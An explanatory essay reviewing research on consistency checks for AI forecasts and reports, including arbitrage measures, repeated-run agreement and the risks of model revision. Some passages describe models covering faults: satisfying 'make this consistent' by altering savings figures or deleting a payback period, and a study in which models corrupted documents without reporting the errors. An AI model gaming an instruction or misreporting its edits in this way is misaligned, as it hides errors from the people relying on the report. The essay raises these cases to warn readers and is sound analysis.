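In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for mistakes in models that may be better at a task than the people checking them. They ask a model questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then check whether its answers are related that way. For example, a team can't win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A group-stage forecast of 40%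 would reveal an error even to someone who knew nothing about the team.

Their chess results show why a source shouldn't be dismissed just because it contradicts itself. Leela Chess Zero, which plays better than any human, rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect the game, so it shouldn't change the rating. In 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 1 in fewer than 0.01%. In a position from a master-level game, the engine recommended a move for Black, then cut its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0% after the move was played. At least one of those estimates was badly wrong, yet Leela would still be a far better adviser than most human players.

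The number of contradictions the researchers found also depended on how they searched. A program that repeatedly altered positions to make the engine's ratings conflict found up to nine times as many serious failures as checking random positions did.

Language models contradicted themselves far more often when making forecasts. The table shows the share of tests in which a model's answers missed the required relationship by a wide margin, which the researchers set at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

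| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Different wordings of a question get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as sports records, do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Forecasts for two related events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4, the more capable model, did much better on the first three tests but only a little better on the last. Prompting it to consider each question with its opposite cut its failures on the first test to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Passing one kind of check was therefore poor evidence that the model would pass another.

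In a third experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases (5%), it refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the researchers made the same suspect's criminal record worse. Fluri and colleagues think the failure rate was fairly low because each case had only a few details, so the model could apply a simple rule. They note that such a rule needn't be legally correct. A model that refused bail to everyone would pass the test. The researchers also warn that finding no violations doesn't show that a model has no faults.

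### Do inconsistent forecasters make worse forecasts?

The outcomes of most of those forecasts were still unknown, so the researchers couldn't tell whether less consistent models were also less accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions with known outcomes that the models couldn't have learned in training. They built forecasters from eight language models, with and without instructions to reason step by step, and measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

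The researchers measured inconsistency by calculating how much money a trader could make from it without risk. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance, and will buy or sell $1 tickets at those prices. A trader sells the forecaster one ticket for each outcome and receives 110 cents. The trader will have to pay $1 on exactly one of the tickets, and so keeps 10 cents whatever happens. This is called arbitrage, and it is impossible if the two chances add up to 100%.

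The measure that Paleka and colleagues use has the same basis, but the trader's reward depends on the logarithms of the prices. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, the guaranteed profit is:

−2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a score of about 0.01, which the researchers use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% give a score of about 0.057. Each pair adds up to 10 points more or less than 100%, but the logarithm gives more weight to errors near certainty. That seems reasonable, since a forecast of 1% is a much stronger claim than one of 50%.

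The researchers applied ten checks to questions from two prediction websites and to questions they generated from news articles. The table shows how strongly the arbitrage measure correlated with the Brier score for some of these checks. A positive correlation means that forecasters who did worse on the check also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Relationship it tests | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
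|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both events | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Either event | P(A or B) is at least as high as P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
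| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was one of the best predictors of accuracy on both datasets. The negation check was useful on one dataset, but on the other, higher consistency went with lower accuracy. The paper's introduction says the consistency measures correlate positively with accuracy on both datasets, which is true of the combined score but not of every check.

The results don't support a general rule that inconsistencies among three or more figures are especially informative. The conditional check connects three figures by multiplication, as the clinic's cost, savings and payback period are connected. But another of the ten checks connects four forecasts, and its correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11.

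Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that even the strong correlations may arise simply because more capable models are better at both consistency and forecasting. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for combined inconsistency. A comparison between forecasters also can't show that a particular forecaster's inconsistent answers are the ones it gets wrong. Evidence about a single forecaster's answers would be closer to what the clinic's managers need, because they have one report and want to know which parts of it to trust.

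Later experiments give mixed results on how consistent newer models are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models tested correctly handled groups of related questions, such as questions about mutually exclusive outcomes. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found inconsistency in all 15 models they tested, including several released in 2026. They measured it by the largest profit that a set of bets, called a Dutch book, could guarantee.

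Each model was given 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate queries, for the chances of 14 events on the next trading day. In one particularly bad case, the model put the chance of a small fall at 40.00%, a small rise at 38.33%, and either of the two at 81.67%, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. If tickets paying $1 for each event were priced at these odds, a trader could buy the first two, sell the third, and keep 3.34 cents whatever the stock did.

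The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. But the models differed much less in accuracy than in consistency. The guaranteed profit was about 100 times as high for the least consistent model as for the most consistent, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may also have learned the outcomes during training, which would distort their accuracy scores. Andrews and Sarkar stress that a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and absurd, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

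In a further test, they asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query, and its inconsistency almost disappeared. A model can make its figures fit one another when they are all in its context, and a model writing a report usually has at least some of its earlier figures there. Agreement within one report is therefore probably weaker evidence than agreement between answers that a model gave separately.

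### Consistency without accuracy

Making a set of forecasts more consistent may not make them more accurate, even if consistency and accuracy often go together. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program that generated related questions and adjusted the forecasts to remove the arbitrage. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks.

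*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which removing a contradiction can improve both forecasts or make one of them worse. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5, but the second outcome can't be more likely than the first. The smallest overall adjustment that removes the conflict moves both forecasts to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the adjustment makes it less accurate.

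The researchers compared several ways of revising forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the web. They asked it each original question and related ones, such as how likely the opposite event was. They tested consistency partly by checking whether its probabilities for a complete set of alternatives added up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the 100% rule |
|---|---|---|
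| A model trained to revise related forecasts together, using their reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest adjustment that removes every conflict | −2.8% | −100% |
| A language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

Negative numbers are improvements. The last two methods both produced perfectly consistent forecasts, but one set was slightly more accurate than the inconsistent originals and the other was less accurate. The two methods that left some conflicts in place improved accuracy the most. Without the original reasoning, the trained model's improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasoning seems to have helped the model work out which forecast to change, which it couldn't tell from the contradiction alone.

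So the absence of contradictions is much weaker evidence that a report is sound if someone has edited the report to remove them. In the Bayes example, an editor who removed every contradiction without correcting the underlying errors would leave 200 unsound reports and 800 sound ones, all consistent. Each would then have a 20% chance of being unsound, rather than 10.5%.

Training a model to forecast can improve its consistency as a side effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model whose violations on the "both events" check, as measured by arbitrage, fell by 75% after such training, though its consistency on negation got worse. The improvement fits the idea that consistency comes partly from knowing more about the subject. If so, forcing the answers to be consistent afterwards would not have the same value.

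Consistency within a single answer can also come from repeating one mistake. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested models on images like an optician's chart. On some charts, every symbol pointed the same way, so a correct answer would give the same direction throughout. Gemini's faster mode was the least accurate system tested, with an accuracy of 43.0%, but it would have passed a consistency check because it gave one direction for the whole chart 96% of the time.

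The same thing can happen in a report. If the clinic's system copied a wrong savings figure from the seller's brochure into Section 4, the summary and a chart, all three would agree, but their agreement would not be evidence that the figure was right.

### Agreement between repeated runs

A clinical study from September 2026 seems to show that consistency is a bad sign. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) asked six models 150 medical licensing exam questions, ten times each. The more often a model repeated the same answer to a question, the lower its explanation tended to score for faithfulness, meaning how well the stated reasons match what drove the answer (correlation −0.466).

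The faithfulness score works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and lists the clinical concepts behind its answer.
2. The researchers remove one of those concepts from the question and ask again.
3. If the answer changes, they count the concept as a real cause of the original answer.
4. They repeat this for each concept and calculate the share that changed the answer.

One question described a newborn with unusual facial features and a heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed the model's answer, but removing the facial features did not. Three of the five concepts the model listed changed its answer when removed, so its score was 0.6. The average across all models and questions was only 0.233, and it was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398).

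These results are weaker evidence against consistency than they seem, because the score counts every change of answer, including those that would have happened anyway. Suppose a model randomly picks answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Two attempts at the same question will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the model would score about 0.42 even if removing a concept had no effect. A model that picks A 95% of the time would score about 0.10. If the models' answers varied as much after concepts were removed as before, this alone would produce a negative correlation between consistency and the score.

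Easy questions could have a similar effect. If a question lists five signs of the same disease, the diagnosis may still be clear after one is removed. A model that used all five signs properly would then give the same correct answer each time and score zero. Bolla and colleagues found lower scores on easier questions. They attribute this to shortcuts and later rationalisation. That is possible, but the experiment can't distinguish it from sound reasoning with plenty of evidence. They acknowledge that clues remaining in the question can distort the score.

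Among the six models, however, MedGemma repeated its answers most often and was also the most accurate, and OpenBioLLM was lowest on both measures.

The paper also contradicts itself. One table gives MiniMax a consistency of 0.91 and MedGemma 0.96, but another lists MiniMax as the most consistent model, at 0.93. The decisive-claim test suggests that this matters little for the main finding, because swapping the two models' ranks wouldn't change a correlation calculated from 900 combinations of model and question. But the discrepancy suggests that the tables may come from different versions of the analysis, which is a reason for somewhat more care with the other figures.

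Different models also agreed on answers while citing different concepts. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by an average of only 8.8%. Overlap is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number of distinct concepts across the two, so two lists of five that share one concept overlap by 11%. Bolla and colleagues conclude that agreement on an answer doesn't mean the models had the same reasons for it. However, one model's lists for the same question overlapped by only about 3% to 14% between runs. The low overlap between models may therefore reflect varied wording, or the number of relevant details in a medical case, as much as any difference in reasoning.

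None of this measures consistency inside a document, since repeated runs can all contain the same contradiction. In a similar case from Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same forecast on all five attempts 95% of the time, yet its forecasts for related events were inconsistent with one another. The clinical study is therefore a reason to be careful with repeated answers, but it isn't evidence that a report free of contradictions is less trustworthy.

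A larger study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), compared repeated answers with correctness instead of faithfulness and found a weak positive link. It analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, 50 per question. The correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and subject. GPT-4.1's answers agreed at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science results, but the answer was wrong in 48% of those. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the error rate at the same level of agreement was 28%. These are older models, but they show that two systems with similarly high agreement can have quite different error rates.

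Repeated runs can still show how easily the conclusion could have been different, which a single report can't. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three AI research agents each analysed identical data samples several times. Two runs of the same agent reached different conclusions 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on the agent. Someone who read only one of those analyses might find no contradiction in it and have no sign that another run would have reached a different conclusion.

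The content of deep research reports can vary much more. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research system the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. The typical report named 162 organisations, products, techniques and other items, and cited 79 web addresses. The median overlap between two reports was 12% for the named items and just over 1% for the addresses, so two reports of typical size would share about 35 items and one or two sources.

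The reports agreed more on countries and hacking groups, of which there are relatively few, than on security products and techniques. Pykälä and Kaski studied one system and one prompt, and they didn't check whether the reports were correct or contradicted each other. Two reports can cover different products and both be right. But someone who had only one of the ten might have taken it for a full account, and checking it for internal contradictions would not have revealed how much it left out that the other nine included.

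## What should be done once a contradiction is found?

The quickest way to remove a contradiction is to change one statement to match the other, but this can replace a correct figure with a wrong one. In a draft of their paper on FIND, Lovering and colleagues wrote that the highest scores on the analysts' financial reports ranged from 7% to 11%. The highest score in the appendix table was 9%. Changing "11" to "9" in the sentence would have made the two agree, but the sentence was right and the table was out of date. The published version gives Claude Sonnet 4 a score of 11%.

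It is safer to work in this order:

1. Confirm that the statements are about the same thing.
2. Trace each statement to its source.
3. Recompute any figure that depends on others.
4. Correct every statement that depends on the wrong one.
5. Reconsider the recommendation.

Tracing comes before recomputing because a correct calculation from a wrong input still gives a wrong result.

### Confirming that the conflict is real

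*Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, has a useful checklist for the first step. Two incompatible claims count as a contradiction only if they concern the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions, at the same time and by the same method of measurement. The text must also present both claims as valid, without withdrawing either or offering it as an alternative.

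This step resolves an apparent contradiction in Lovering and colleagues' paper. According to the abstract, GPT-5 made 196 suggestions about 50 computational linguistics papers, and 136 of them (a precision of 69.4%) were real inconsistencies that the original authors had missed. A later table gives a precision of 72.1% for the 25 papers with no known inconsistency and 70.1% for the 25 whose authors had corrected one. The precision for all 50 papers should lie between those two figures, but 69.4% is below both.

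The table also gives the average number of suggestions per paper, 4.4 for one half and 3.9 for the other. Allowing for rounding, GPT-5 made between 109 and 111 suggestions about the first 25 papers and 97 or 98 about the rest. Only one whole number in each range can produce the printed precision:

| Papers | Suggestions | Real inconsistencies | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known inconsistency | 111 | 80 | 72.1% |
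| One known inconsistency | 97 | 68 | 70.1% |
| All 50 | 208 | 148 | 71.2% |
| All 50, without the 12 known inconsistencies that GPT-5 found | 196 | 136 | 69.4% |

Subtracting the 12 known inconsistencies from both totals gives exactly the abstract's figures. The counts of real inconsistencies are inferred from the printed numbers, but they fit the appendix's explanation that the abstract leaves out the 12. Changing the abstract to "148 out of 208" to match the table would have introduced an error, because the authors had found 12 of the 148 themselves.

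A conflict on the web page where Lovering and colleagues summarise the paper can't be resolved this way. The page defines precision as the share of GPT-5's findings that exactly match the planted inconsistency, and reports it as 53%. But each document has one planted inconsistency and GPT-5 averaged 2.6 findings per document, so precision under that definition could be at most about 40%. The paper defines precision as the share of findings that graders judged to be real inconsistencies, which has no such limit. The error is therefore probably in the web page's definition, not the 53%.

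### Finding out which statement is wrong

Sometimes a document contains enough information to show which figure is wrong. An appendix to the same paper reports that the LLM judge accepted more than one answer in 13 of 2,940 responses, or "less than 0.05%", but 13 of 2,940 is 0.44%. A table lists the counts for each of the seven models, and they add up to 13. Each model gave 420 responses, for a total of 2,940. Since both counts are right, the percentage must be wrong, and someone probably meant to write "less than 0.5%".

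More often, any of several corrections would make the figures agree. In the draft's conflicting running times, either the total of 6 hours should have been about 15 hours or the 2.1 minutes per document should have been about 0.9. The published table gives 0.9 minutes for this model and 2.1 for the one in the next row. Someone probably copied a figure from the wrong row, but a reader of the draft couldn't have known this without the original timings.

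The clinic's managers are in the same position. If they trace the $600,000 to the seller's quote, the $30,000 to the clinic's own accounts and the 14 months to a brochure about a larger clinic, the payback period is the figure to correct. But if the accounts covered only one of the clinic's two sites, the savings figure would be wrong instead. The report would read the same in both cases, so the managers can't find out which figure is wrong by rereading it.

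The mistake may also be the reader's. *ISA 720 (Revised)*, an auditing standard from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), covers conflicts between a company's financial statements and the rest of its annual report. It allows for errors in either part and for cases where the auditor's own understanding of the company needs updating.

Asking a model which figure is right is a poor substitute for tracing the source. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models, with no documents to consult, on 59 questions whose answers differed between a published text and its official correction. Of the 295 answers, 167 matched neither version, 70 matched the correction, 57 repeated the error, and only one was an admission of not knowing. Asking several models wouldn't have helped on a question about safety tests for food packaging, because all five gave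 the superseded answer that a certain test wasn't mandatory.

Those questions were about texts known to have contained errors, so the rate for ordinary figures could be much lower. Models can also do better when they can search. *CLFEC* (2026), a study of error correction in Chinese professional writing, describes a model that found conflicting data and searched again. It found that one source was out of date and kept the original text, which was correct.

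### Correcting the rest of the report

Correcting a wrong figure can leave errors in other figures that were based on it. The draft by Lovering and colleagues stated that up to 83 of 420 test documents were too long for the models and lost part of their text. The published paper corrects the total to 375 by leaving out the 45 financial reports, but it still gives the number of shortened documents as up to 83. If any of the 45 reports were counted in the 83, that figure is now too high, and the paper doesn't give enough detail to check.

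In the clinic report, a payback period of 20 months would affect the summary, the conclusion, any chart of savings over time and any comparison with rival software. It would also affect the recommendation, because the managers will wait at most 18 months. With savings of $30,000 a month, the software would meet that limit only if the price fell to $540,000. Correcting the summary but not the recommendation would make the figures consistent but leave the managers with advice they shouldn't follow.

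### Asking a model to make the report consistent

A model can satisfy the instruction "make this report consistent" without finding out what is true. In the clinic report, it could raise the savings to $42,900 a month. All three figures would then agree and the recommendation would look sound, but the managers would lose the only visible sign of a fault. The model could also delete the payback period, much as the revision method of Mündler and colleagues deleted a disputed date of birth.

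A second attempt is more likely to help if it uses new information. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites tests on reasoning tasks in which models that revised their answers without outside feedback sometimes kept their errors or introduced new ones. It recommends counting corrections and new errors separately, because a single accuracy score can hide both.

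No published experiment seems to have measured both internal consistency and factual accuracy before and after a model revised a full report. The closest evidence is probably the forecasting experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which an untrained model made a set of forecasts perfectly consistent but slightly less accurate. Studies of report revision measure other qualities, and their results are a reason for caution.

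In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had five deep research systems write and then revise reports. In one test, the only instruction was to reflect on the report and revise it. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points, averaged over three sets of questions. It omits the fifth system, which doesn't produce citations.

| System | Coverage of required content | Cited claims that their sources support | Presentation |
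|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | −2.1 | −6.6 | +1.5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | −5.9 | −61.3 | +4.4 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | +3.6 | −5.5 | −0.1 |
| DR Tulu | −0.5 | −4.1 | −1.4 |

When the two commercial systems, OpenAI's and Perplexity's, revised their reports, the presentation improved but the support for their citations got worse. Sixty-eight percent of the revised reports from Perplexity's Sonar had no citations. A reader who finds a contradiction in a revised report may therefore no longer be able to trace either statement to a source.

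Revisions did damage even when the feedback asked for a specific piece of missing content. The systems usually added the content, but the revised drafts did worse on an average of 31% of the requirements that the earlier draft had fully or partly met. Later revisions could also undo earlier corrections. The fourth version of Sonar's report satisfied only 66% of the requests made up to that point. The systems did less damage when one message contained several requests, which is a reason to collect all the corrections before asking for a revision.

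Chen and colleagues also tried giving the revision to a separate model. With OpenAI's system, this cut the share of damaged content from 29.6% to 10.7%, but support for citations fell by 30.4 points instead of 22.2.

Even methods designed to correct facts can damage true statements. *FactCorrector* (2026) reports that its method corrected 67.4% of incorrect claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of correct ones. At those rates, it would correct about 7 errors in a report with 10 incorrect claims and 90 correct ones, but lose or alter about 25 of the correct claims. Some of the lost claims may be unimportant, but a general revision is riskier for a report with few errors than for one with many. Similarly, *CLFEC* found that models changed style and wording when a text had no obvious errors, even when instructed not to.

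Repeated editing makes the problem worse. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave models pairs of tasks that should restore the original document, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging them again. The three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) lost 3% to 6% of the similarity score after two edits and 19% to 29% after 20. The errors were few but severe, and the models didn't report them. In a further test, giving four models basic tools for editing files and running code made the results slightly worse.

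Reorganising a whole document is harder than replacing one figure, and newer models may do better. Still, it makes sense to give a model as little freedom as possible. *LongSumEval* (2026) does this with a prompt for correcting summaries that supplies the correct facts and tells the model to add or remove only what consistency requires. Since models don't always follow such instructions, someone should then compare the two versions with a program that marks every change. If only one figure is wrong, it is simpler for a person to correct it.

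### Designing reports that contradict themselves less

One preventive design is to keep every important figure in a single table that all sections share. For the clinic, it would look like this:

| Name | Value | Source or formula |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $600,000 | Seller's quote |
| Monthly savings | $30,000 | Clinic's accounts |
| Payback period | 20 months | Cost / monthly savings |

A program calculates the payback period, and each section inserts figures from one table instead of having the model write them from memory. The summary then can't give a payback period of 14 months while the table gives 20. If someone corrects the savings, the payback period changes in every section.

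In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, a model's forecasts became almost perfectly consistent when it made them all in one answer, which is some indirect evidence for keeping figures together. But a wrong entry in a shared table spreads through the whole report, where no conflicting figure will expose it, so the source column is essential. A model can also still describe a correct number wrongly, for example by calling the $30,000 a yearly saving.

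Writing the summary last should also help if someone updates it after every later correction. But no experiment appears to have isolated the effect of using a shared table or of writing the summary last.

A separate checking pass can catch what these designs miss. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that turns source documents into linked wiki pages. Fixed rules find broken links and missing sections, while a language model looks for unsupported facts and contradictions between pages. The system finishes with three rounds of repairs that alternate between code and the model, partly to catch errors that earlier repairs introduced. A report needs a similar recheck after its last correction.

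The best evidence that checking reduces inconsistencies comes from psychology journals. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares two journals that began using the program statcheck in peer review with two similar journals that didn't, before and after the change. It covers more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistical results. Inconsistent p-values became much less common in the journals that used statcheck. The journals chose whether to adopt it, so other changes in their practices may have contributed. The study measured only consistency, so some authors could have made the numbers agree by changing one that was correct.
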